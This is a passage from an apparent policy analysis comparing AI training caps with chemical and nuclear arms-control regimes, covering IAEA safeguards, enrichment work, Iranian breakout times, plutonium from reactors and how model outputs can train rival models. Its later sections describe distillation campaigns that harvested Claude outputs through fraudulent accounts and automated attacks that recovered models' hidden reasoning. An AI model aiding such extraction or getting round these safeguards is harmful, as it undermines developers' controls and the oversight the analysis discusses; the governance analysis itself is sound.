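The hard cap is a weaker precedent for AI than the tiers. The members agreed to a one-tonne cap because almost nobody wanted to buy the chemicals it covers. A few laboratories needed small amounts for medical research or for testing protective clothing, and the cap allows more than they need. The convention set no cap on chemicals that industry wanted in large amounts, such as phosgene, even though phosgene killed many people in the First World War.

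Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have a very large civilian market. Companies use them to write software and answer customers' questions, and the developers depend on the income. By the criteria in the OPCW's annex, these models resemble Schedule 3 chemicals much more than Schedule 1 chemicals. If negotiators followed the chemical precedent closely, they would require reports and occasional inspections but let developers train as many frontier models as they liked.

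A supporter of a cap could reply that the comparison should be with models beyond some threshold of danger, not with those on sale today. Models that nobody has trained have no customers yet, and a cap set above current models would leave every existing product on the market, much as the convention let the plastics industry keep using phosgene. The annex also treats civilian use as only one of several criteria, so members could in principle put something sufficiently dangerous in Schedule 1 even if people would pay for it.

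The reply is partly convincing, especially if governments act before the market for such models exists, but it is weaker about what happens later. The most dangerous AI model may also be the most profitable, since a model that is better at designing medicines is probably also better at designing poisons. This is usually not true of chemicals, and a plastics manufacturer gains nothing from a deadlier form of phosgene. Investors already pay for chips because they expect to sell more capable models, so a cap on AI would cost its members more each year, whereas the cap on nerve agents has cost industry next to nothing since 1997. The convention offers a design for such a cap but little evidence that states would keep to it.

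Negotiators would also have to decide how much training makes a model dangerous. Chemists can measure the toxicity of a new substance in a tiny sample and then recommend a schedule for it. Evaluators can't test a model above the cap until someone has trained it, which the cap is meant to prevent. But they could test models just below the cap and lower it if the results were alarming.

If states accepted a cap of this kind, they might still want an exception for research and defence, as they have for nerve agents. Each country could have one declared site for training models above the cap, with a limit on its chips, 180 days' notice of its plans and inspectors' instruments on the machines. Secret work elsewhere would then be easier to recognise as a violation, because runs of that size would be allowed nowhere else. But the exception is much safer for chemicals. If a country makes ten kilograms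 of sarin to test gas masks, each test uses up some of that supply, whereas it can copy the model from a single permitted training run as often as it likes.

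## How do nuclear rules separate civilian material from weapon material?

The cap on nerve agents was easy to accept because hardly anyone wanted to buy them, but uranium has many buyers because most nuclear power stations run on it. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce either. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside ordinary reactors as they run.

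Nuclear rules leave most of this activity legal but require states to account for their material, so that others would notice in time if some of it went towards a weapon.

### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. Countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no deadline for giving up their weapons, although Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire a nuclear weapon. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

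Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars all members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to them unless the material will be under safeguards.

Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans making a bomb but doesn't limit how close a country may come to making one. A member may enrich as much uranium as it likes, to any level, if it declares the work, admits inspectors and keeps the purpose peaceful. It may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

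The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that let them withdraw material from safeguards (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

### Keeping the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which at a declared site resemble an audit. The operator records how much material was there at the start of a period, how much arrived and how much left, and the inspectors check whether the amount remaining matches the records. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

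Some difference between a plant's records and its measured stock is normal, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, a 10-kilogram error would look the same in the records as a 10-kilogram theft. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and laboratory samples.

The IAEA decides how much missing material matters using the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one explosive device. This amount allows for losses during manufacture. The agency's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

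| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built its conversion plants and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA decides how often to inspect using the detection time, which should roughly match the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs far more frequent checks than a store of fresh reactor fuel. Inspectors look for both the sudden removal of a whole significant quantity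 and small thefts that add up to one over an accounting period.

The thresholds are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

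Inspectors can also audit only the facilities they know about. Baker found that the older safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. After such failures came to light in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. As of 2023, Baker knew of no major failure under the stronger system, but it had faced only a few known attempts to cheat.

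The treaty also leaves a gap in safeguards because it prohibits nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. A country may take uranium out of safeguards while using it for naval propulsion. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and confirm that none of the material will go into weapons. Some navies use highly enriched uranium as fuel, so this exemption could put weapon-usable material where inspectors cannot routinely check it.

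### The work already in reactor fuel

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). They start from a value function, which gives a number to each kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

The value is zero for an equal mixture and rises as the uranium approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. A plant's work is the total value of its output minus the total value of its input. The output includes both the enriched product and the "tails", the leftover uranium with most of its uranium-235 removed.

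Take one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, made from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with tails at 0.3 per cent. The same amount of uranium-235 must come out as went in, so the plant needs

(0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of natural uranium,

and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The value function gives 1.758 for each kilogram of product, 5.771 for tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. The work is

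1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

If the plant first enriches the uranium to 4 per cent, it needs about 27 kilograms of that material for each kilogram of final product. Making it takes 5.28 SWU per kilogram, or 143 SWU in total, which leaves only 50 for the second stage. This split assumes that the second stage leaves tails at the natural concentration, which return to the start of the process. If the second stage also depletes its tails to 0.3 per cent, the first stage takes 128 SWU and the second takes 65. Either way, reactor fuel has already received two-thirds to three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

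Most of the work of enrichment goes into removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is gone by the time the material reaches 4 per cent uranium-235. The plant starts with 218 kilograms and has 27 left at that point. The table continues the calculation, using the same assumption that gave the figure of 143.

| Uranium-235 | Needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work already done | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
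| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 193 SWU |
| 4 per cent | 27 kg | 143 SWU | 50 SWU |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 16 SWU |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 4 SWU |

### Three caps on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The technical annex, EEAS's *Annex I*, held Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years, and to an enrichment level of 3.67 per cent for fifteen. An analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, lists a third limit of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, also for fifteen years. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.

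The arithmetic shows why the negotiators wanted all three. A significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is about 28 kilograms, and producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly one SWU a year, which is probably a slight overestimate.

| What Iran starts with | Work left for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
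|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| Natural uranium and the permitted stock | 4,415 SWU | 10 months |
| As much 3.67 per cent uranium as it needs | 1,457 SWU | 3½ months |
| As much 20 per cent uranium as it needs | 433 SWU | 1 month |
| As much 60 per cent uranium as it needs | 114 SWU | 8 days |

These times assume no delays for rearranging the centrifuges. With all three caps, breakout would take most of a year, close to the American aim of at least twelve months. Without the cap on stocks, Iran could have stored several times as much reactor-grade uranium and cut breakout time to three and a half months while keeping to the other two limits. Without the cap on enrichment level, it could have held a small stock that was almost weapon-grade. With four times as many centrifuges, it could have reached breakout in under three months, even from the permitted stock.

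The annex also let Iran test newer centrifuges, but only if the tests did not accumulate enriched uranium. For the two most advanced models, it required welded pipes that mixed the enriched and depleted streams back together after each test, so Iran could learn how well a machine worked without keeping its product. By the eighth year, Iran could begin to build and store advanced machines, which the Bipartisan Policy Center described as a "surge capacity" for when the early limits ended.

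The agreement failed before then. The United States left it in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded all of the agreement's limits, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). In that statement, Britain, France and Germany explain why they restored UN sanctions in September 2025 and, citing the IAEA, put Iran's enriched uranium at 48 times the permitted amount. The restored resolutions again prohibit Iran from enriching any uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran rejects this, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) declared in a letter of 18 October 2025 that the Security Council resolution endorsing the agreement had expired that day.

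Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have seen none of the bombed sites since the first strikes (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). They have never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, four Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

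The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That uranium contains enough uranium-235 for ten significant quantities. By the figures above, a hidden plant with only 200 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich one of those quantities to 90 per cent in about seven months.

### The cut-off that never came

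The Iran agreement limited one country, but many governments also want a worldwide ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, usually called the fissile material cut-off. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate to negotiate a verifiable ban on production. The mandate did not specify whether the treaty should cover material states had already made. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who had consulted the other delegations, reported that they could raise existing stocks during the negotiations.

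That compromise postponed the main dispute. Suppose one country has 4,000 kilograms of weapon plutonium (500 significant quantities) and its rival has 1,000 (125 significant quantities). A ban on new production would make that four-to-one ratio permanent. Pakistan objects to such a ban because it believes that India has the larger stock and could keep its advantage, and it has blocked negotiations at the Conference since 2009. India and the main nuclear powers prefer a treaty that covers only future production. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have already said that they stopped making such material for weapons, so that treaty would change little for them.

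A narrow treaty would still stop arsenals from growing beyond what existing material allows, and governments would not have to reveal how much they hold. But inspectors who found undeclared plutonium would need to know whether a state had made it before or after the ban. Chemists can help by measuring the americium in a sample, which indicates when the plutonium was last purified, because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate.

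More than thirty years after the mandate, there is still no treaty. The wider bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also in poor condition. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that that treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row.

### Chips as centrifuges

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, since both are physical inputs whose supply governments might control. But chips are more like centrifuges, because they can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. In that comparison, FLOP correspond to separative work and model weights to enriched uranium.

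On this reading, a limit on chips should be set by their total computing capacity rather than their number. The Iran agreement could simply limit the number of centrifuges because it also specified their type. An AI agreement that allowed 100,000 chips of any type would permit more computing with each new generation of chips. An AI agreement could also borrow the nuclear rule on exports and let suppliers sell large numbers of chips only to data centres that accept inspection.

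Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector could count them without the 1 per cent error that comes with measuring plutonium in a plant full of liquid. But chips missing from the records would be harder to find than nuclear material, because they don't leave traces like the uranium particles that can turn up in environmental samples.

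The comparison with centrifuges fails because a country doesn't need them to generate nuclear power. Many countries run reactors on imported fuel and own no enrichment plant, so an inspector who finds centrifuges there knows that something is wrong. A country that wanted only to run AI models would still need chips, and the large clusters that serve models well can usually train them too.

A weaker form of the nuclear bargain might still work for AI. States could give up training the most capable models in exchange for access to them, much as Article IV offers reactors to countries that renounce the bomb. They wouldn't need large clusters of their own, since a provider could run the models for them. But the provider could cut off access in a moment, whereas a reactor keeps running on the fuel already inside it. Governments might not accept that dependence, especially after seeing the nuclear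 powers make so little progress on disarmament.

Armed forces would probably want an exemption for classified computing like the one for naval fuel. It would leave a much larger gap in inspection than the naval one does. Submarine fuel needs chemical processing, and sometimes further enrichment, before it can go into a bomb, but a military cluster exempted from inspection for running models could begin a training run the same day. If the parties allowed such an exemption at all, they would need a low limit on the number of chips it covered.

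Iran's experience also weakens Baker's argument that states would probably agree to disclose where their data centres are, since nearly all had disclosed their nuclear sites. Baker made that argument before two bombing campaigns followed IAEA findings on Iran. Iran now accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. The attackers already knew about the main sites from their own intelligence, but a government asked to list its most important data centres may still fear that they will be bombed as Natanz was.

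### The pre-trained model as reactor fuel

A model pre-trained under an agreement's cap would resemble reactor fuel, because its owner has already done much of the work towards a stronger model. Suppose a forbidden model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the agreement allows the first three-quarters of that. The example cluster, which trains a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in 90 days, would need 120 days to train the forbidden model from scratch, but only 30 to finish it from the permitted one.

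Inspectors would have to check that cluster at least once a month to have a chance of catching the run before it ended. If the parties wanted a year's warning, they would have to cut the available computing power to about a twelfth. As with Iran, limiting the level of the permitted product gives little protection without also limiting the capacity to improve it.

Pre-training's share of the work depends on what the parties count. For the Beam model, pre-training took a little under a third of all chip time. If the parties left out the chips that only generated attempts for reinforcement learning, its share would rise to about 70 or 75 per cent, similar to the share of enrichment work already done in reactor fuel. The reactor fuel figure also depends on an assumption, in this case about the tails, but once engineers state it, the value function gives a single answer.

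An AI inspector has no formula for calculating how far a model is from a dangerous capability. The next tenth of the training computation may add almost nothing to the model's abilities, or a great deal. A pre-trained model may also be dangerous without further work, whereas uranium enriched to 4 per cent cannot produce a nuclear explosion in any quantity.

The third Iranian cap, on stocks, has no direct counterpart in AI. Iran needed about 840 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium for one bomb and could keep only 203, so the cap gave protection. A similar cap on pre-trained models would give little, because post-training does not use up the model it starts from. A developer can make any number of stronger versions from one permitted model, so allowing ten such models instead of a hundred would hardly delay the developer.

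The rule on testing centrifuges carries over a little better. An agreement could permit experimental training runs above the cap if the developer deleted the weights afterwards under observation, just as Iran had to mix its enriched uranium back together. But inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had saved a copy than to see that pipes were welded. The developer would also keep what it had learned about training methods.

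### Models from before the agreement

An AI agreement would have to settle whether it covers existing models, just as the 1995 mandate left open whether a treaty would cover existing stocks of fissile material. If it covered only new training, every party would keep the models it already had, and the leading country would keep its lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way. A country a year behind might well take Pakistan's position and insist that the agreement cover what others already have.

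If the agreement also covered existing models, the parties could require companies to delete their most capable ones or stop running them. Companies would then lose products that customers already use, whereas a cut-off treaty would not require power stations to shut down. The other parties also could not confirm that a model had been deleted, because a copy of its weights fits on a drive and is easier to hide than a guarded store of plutonium.

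A compromise would let owners keep their old models but treat any further training of them as new production. The cap would then apply to all the computation used to train a model, including computation from before the agreement. Owners could still run models already above the cap, but could improve them only for listed purposes such as safety repairs. This would prevent a developer from getting around the cap by building a new model from an old one. A developer could still use the old model's answers to train a smaller model, a shortcut with no equivalent for plutonium.

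Inspectors would also need to tell old models from new ones, but weights contain nothing that shows their age, as americium does in plutonium. Developers could register a digital fingerprint of each model on the day the limits take effect. This is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does, and it need not reveal the weights. Inspectors could treat any large model without a registered fingerprint as new unless its owner proves otherwise.

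The cap would determine how long the dispute mattered. Plutonium made in 1960 still works in a bomb, but an old model can lose its advantage as training methods improve. Under a fixed cap, countries that were behind could eventually train models as good as the old ones within the rules. If the cap fell each year to keep capability constant, they never could, and the models from before the agreement would stay the best that anyone was allowed to have. The falling cap is therefore safer, but it would give those countries a permanent grievance.

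## Can a permitted activity produce the ingredients of a forbidden one?

A bomb can be made from enriched uranium or from plutonium, which every uranium-fuelled power station produces as it runs. Running an AI model has a similar side effect, because the text it writes for users can also be used to train another model. A state that accepted limits on training but not on inference would therefore keep a source of training data.

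### Plutonium from a power station

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 atom absorbs a neutron, it soon decays into plutonium-239, the form that weapon designers prefer. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of this plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier forms such as plutonium-240, which make a weapon harder to design.

In *Plutonium Discharge Rates and Spent Nuclear Fuel Inventory Estimates for Nuclear Reactors*, Castle, Hoiland and colleagues (2012) estimated that a typical one-gigawatt pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, discharges about 218 kilograms of plutonium a year when it runs 90 per cent of the time. That is 27 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The plutonium makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the roughly 20 tonnes of fuel that leave the reactor each year.

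The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with material so radioactive that nobody can safely handle the fuel without heavy shielding. To extract the plutonium, operators have to cut up the fuel by remote control behind thick walls, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. The National Academies list the difficulty of stealing spent fuel among the advantages of leaving it unprocessed. Separating the plutonium removes most of this protection.

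### India's peaceful explosion

India showed how a civilian nuclear programme could supply a bomb. Canada had given it a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States had provided the heavy water. India had its own reprocessing plant next to the reactor at Trombay. On 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The US State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* concluded that the plutonium had "almost certainly" come from CIRUS.

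India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that an explosive could be peaceful. The United States had rejected that reading in a formal note in 1970. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), written by a State Department official on the day of the test, reviewed what Indian officials had said about their plans and found no deception. Neither supplier had secured inspections strong enough to settle the matter before the test.

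The test still caught Washington by surprise, partly because US intelligence agencies had given India low priority, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Canada penalized India by ending its supply of reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as supplier.

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

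CIRUS was a research reactor, not a power station. Power stations normally leave their fuel in place for several years, so their plutonium contains much more of the unwanted heavier forms. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 93 per cent plutonium-239, but plutonium from the typical reactor that Castle and colleagues describe is only 51 per cent. Experts disagree about whether anyone could make a useful weapon from such plutonium.

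The official American answer is yes. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that even a simple bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium would explode with the force of at least one or a few thousand tons of TNT, and that an advanced nuclear state could use it to make weapons about as good as those made with weapons-grade plutonium. It also acknowledges that every state that has built plutonium weapons has chosen weapons-grade.

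Pellaud (2002), in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling*, considers reactor-grade plutonium only "conceivably usable". He writes that none of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 is known to have used it. The United States says it tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, but Pellaud argues that today's definitions would put that plutonium in a better, intermediate grade. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi goes further and calls heavily irradiated plutonium "effectively demilitarized".

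The disagreement is partly about what counts as a weapon. Pellaud accepts that a capable state could in principle build a crude device, and the Department of Energy accepts that the material is inconvenient. An army wants weapons it can store for years and whose force it can predict, while a government that wants to frighten its neighbours might settle for less. Outsiders can't fully check the official claim because the detailed evidence is secret. Pellaud wants the industry to recycle plutonium as fuel, which milder rules would make easier.

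International inspectors apply the same safeguards to nearly every grade of plutonium, whatever the answer. This seems sensible even if Pellaud is right, because an operator can get better plutonium by taking fuel out early, though the fuel then yields less electricity. Pellaud himself notes that some civilian spent fuel now in storage contains high-quality material.

### Closing the route at reprocessing

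By 1976 more than 30 countries had nuclear power stations or planned to build them, and the 1973 oil crisis had made the stations more attractive. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, President Ford (1976) sought to limit reprocessing rather than the spread of reactors. He said that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of proliferation, and that countries should use more nuclear power whether or not reprocessing went ahead. He asked all suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. Countries that did without such plants would get reliable supplies of fuel and help with their spent fuel.

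This was possible because a reactor does not need reprocessing. It can run on fresh uranium, and its owner can store the spent fuel.

Jimmy Carter took a firmer line in 1977. According to PBS, Ford's wording had left room for an American reprocessing plant at Barnwell to open later, whereas Carter opposed reprocessing everywhere. DeVolpi believes Carter's decision had essentially no influence abroad. Other large nuclear countries kept reprocessing, and the plutonium they separated is still in storage. *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts declared civilian plutonium stocks at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, up 5 tonnes in a year.

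| Owner | Declared civilian plutonium (tonnes) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 | 14,600 |
| France | 99.3 | 12,400 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 8,300 |
| United States | 49.4 | 6,200 |
| Japan | 44.4 | 5,600 |

The American figure is mostly surplus military plutonium, much of it probably still in the form of weapon parts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that 140 tonnes of plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Even without the American figure, the declared civilian stocks are more than twice that amount.

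DeVolpi nevertheless judges the wider policy too harshly. States without nuclear weapons own only about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium. Nearly all of it belongs to Japan, which keeps most of its share in Britain and France. According to Ford, South Korea and Taiwan had already given up reprocessing under American pressure. Controls on reprocessing did little to reduce the total stock, but they probably helped to limit it to a few countries.

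About 232 of the 379 tonnes are outside international safeguards, so other countries depend on the owners' promises, which can weaken. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dispose of weapon plutonium and offered the material to industry. In October Russia formally left an agreement that required it to dispose of weapon plutonium.

### From outputs back to training

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. A developer might have a model attempt many mathematics problems a hundred times each, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune the model on the rest. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, the developer gets about ten correct solutions to it. Training on these solutions can improve the model because the check adds information about which attempts are correct, which the model could not reliably tell on its own. Reinforcement learning repeats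 this process, with each improved model making the next round of attempts.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning or its judgements of which answers are better. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

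In a year, the cluster in the earlier example could generate about twelve times as much text as its model was trained on. Ordinary service to customers produces such text anyway, though much of it would be repetitive or wrong, so a developer would have to select from it.

### Copying through public access

The developer of a student model doesn't need to own the teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October Anthropic was accusing seven companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic says Alibaba's operators made Claude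 write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the results to fine-tune three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

American security agencies support the general accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and claims that it significantly shortened their work and cut their costs.

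Outsiders should treat these claims with some care. The accusers are either competitors of the accused companies or part of a government that competes with them, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Later reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relied largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published the server logs or training data that could confirm those reports, and that two models can give similar answers without one having learned from the other. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a student model gained, because a company that already has a strong model may learn little from a million more answers.

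A rough calculation nevertheless shows why a cap on training might miss this kind of copying. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens in all. A developer who fine-tuned a student with 10 billion parameters on all of it would use

6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Pre-training the same student on 15 trillion tokens takes a hundred times as much, 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The two runs together stay under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose, although the teacher's training may have far exceeded it. The fine-tuning run alone falls below their proposal's monitoring threshold, so inspectors would notice it only if they added it to the student's earlier training.

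### The fuel cycle compared

The comparison with nuclear fuel works step by step:

| Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|
| A reactor produces electricity, and plutonium along with it | Inference produces answers, and possible training data along with them |
| Spent fuel holds the plutonium, mixed with waste | Stored outputs hold useful examples, mixed with poor ones |
| Reprocessing separates the plutonium | A developer selects outputs and trains a model on them |
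| The plutonium can become new fuel or a weapon | The new model can do permitted or forbidden work |

The comparison between spent fuel and AI outputs is weakest at the second step. A power company keeps its spent fuel on site, under shielding, and has no reason to give it to the people who buy its electricity. An AI company's customers pay for the outputs themselves, which they can read, store and pass on, and the same text can train any number of student models. President Ford hoped that suppliers of reactor fuel would also arrange for the spent fuel, but an AI company can't take back the answers it has already delivered, even if it closes the customer's account.

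Companies can withhold part of a model's output. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it because it contains information that the answer leaves out. Hiding it is the closest AI equivalent to leaving plutonium in spent fuel. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54 per cent of the time with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Anthropic claimed on 12 October that its measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and Anthropic's figure is based on early evidence about campaigns it could detect.

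The final answers remain available. Like reactor-grade plutonium, they are less convenient but may still be good enough. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless programming help may learn skills that also work for attacking computer networks. Developers can also buy conversations from third parties. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this route is much harder to block than direct attacks.

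India's experience suggests that terms of service will not be enough either. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, much as India's suppliers restricted it to peaceful purposes. In both cases the supplier has few ways to see what the customer does later, and its main penalty is to stop supplying. The customer can then turn to another supplier, as India did to the Soviet Union. IBTimes UK relays claims that the Chinese companies turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. If those claims are true, access restrictions would work only if all the leading providers adopted them. Ford wanted all nuclear suppliers to act together for the same reason.

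None of these restrictions affects a developer that trains on the outputs of its own models. If the parties wanted to leave inference free, they would have to control the later training run, as nuclear policy controls reprocessing. This would burden AI developers more than it burdened power companies, which could give up reprocessing and still sell electricity, because AI developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their progress. It would also be harder to monitor. A reprocessing plant is a specialised building that a satellite could photograph in 1966, but a developer can fine-tune a student model on a small part of an ordinary cluster.

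The parties could also forbid training on the outputs of any model above the cap. This would address distillation directly, since the size of the student's training run is a poor measure of what it learned from the teacher. Inspectors with access to a developer's training data could enforce the rule against obvious cases, such as millions of saved exchanges with a known model. They would have more trouble with text bought from a broker or collected from the internet, because they could not reliably tell which model wrote it.

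### Generation inside a training run

An agreement would also have to settle whether the attempts a model generates for reinforcement learning count towards a limit on training. Producing them is inference, even though the developer wants them only for training.

The effect of leaving generation out of a limit depends on whether the limit is measured in chip time or FLOP. Generation took about four-fifths of the chip time in Beam's reinforcement learning, so a limit on chip time that left it out would allow five to six times as much of this training as a limit that counted it. Generation's share of FLOP may be much smaller, because chips are much less efficient at generation than at training. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so if the developer trains once on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total. If the developer discards three attempts out of four,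 generation takes 8N for every 6N of training, or 57 per cent of the total.

That last case is a good reason to count generation. If generation didn't count, a developer could shift more of the work to it by generating many more attempts and training only on the best.

But if the rule covered only generation during the training run, the developer could generate the attempts in advance, on the machines that serve customers, and store them. A rule that covered all generation that might be useful for training would go too far. Almost any output might be useful, so the limit on training would also limit inference.

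A workable compromise would count the compute used to generate text toward the training limit once a developer selects from that text for training, no matter when or where the model wrote it. Customer conversations would not count until the developer used them for training. Discarded attempts would count too, since choosing among them is part of what improves the model. For text of unknown origin, the parties could assume a standard amount of compute per token. Developers would have to keep records of where their training data came from, and they would have an incentive to leave out the attempts they discarded.

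Even this rule would do little about distillation. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating the 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens in the earlier calculation took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Adding that to the student's total brings it to about 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, still under the proposed cap. The student benefits mainly from the computation that went into training the teacher. If the parties counted that computation toward every student's total, they would rule out the small, cheap models that developers now distil for their customers.

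## What happens when a treaty counts only deployed weapons?

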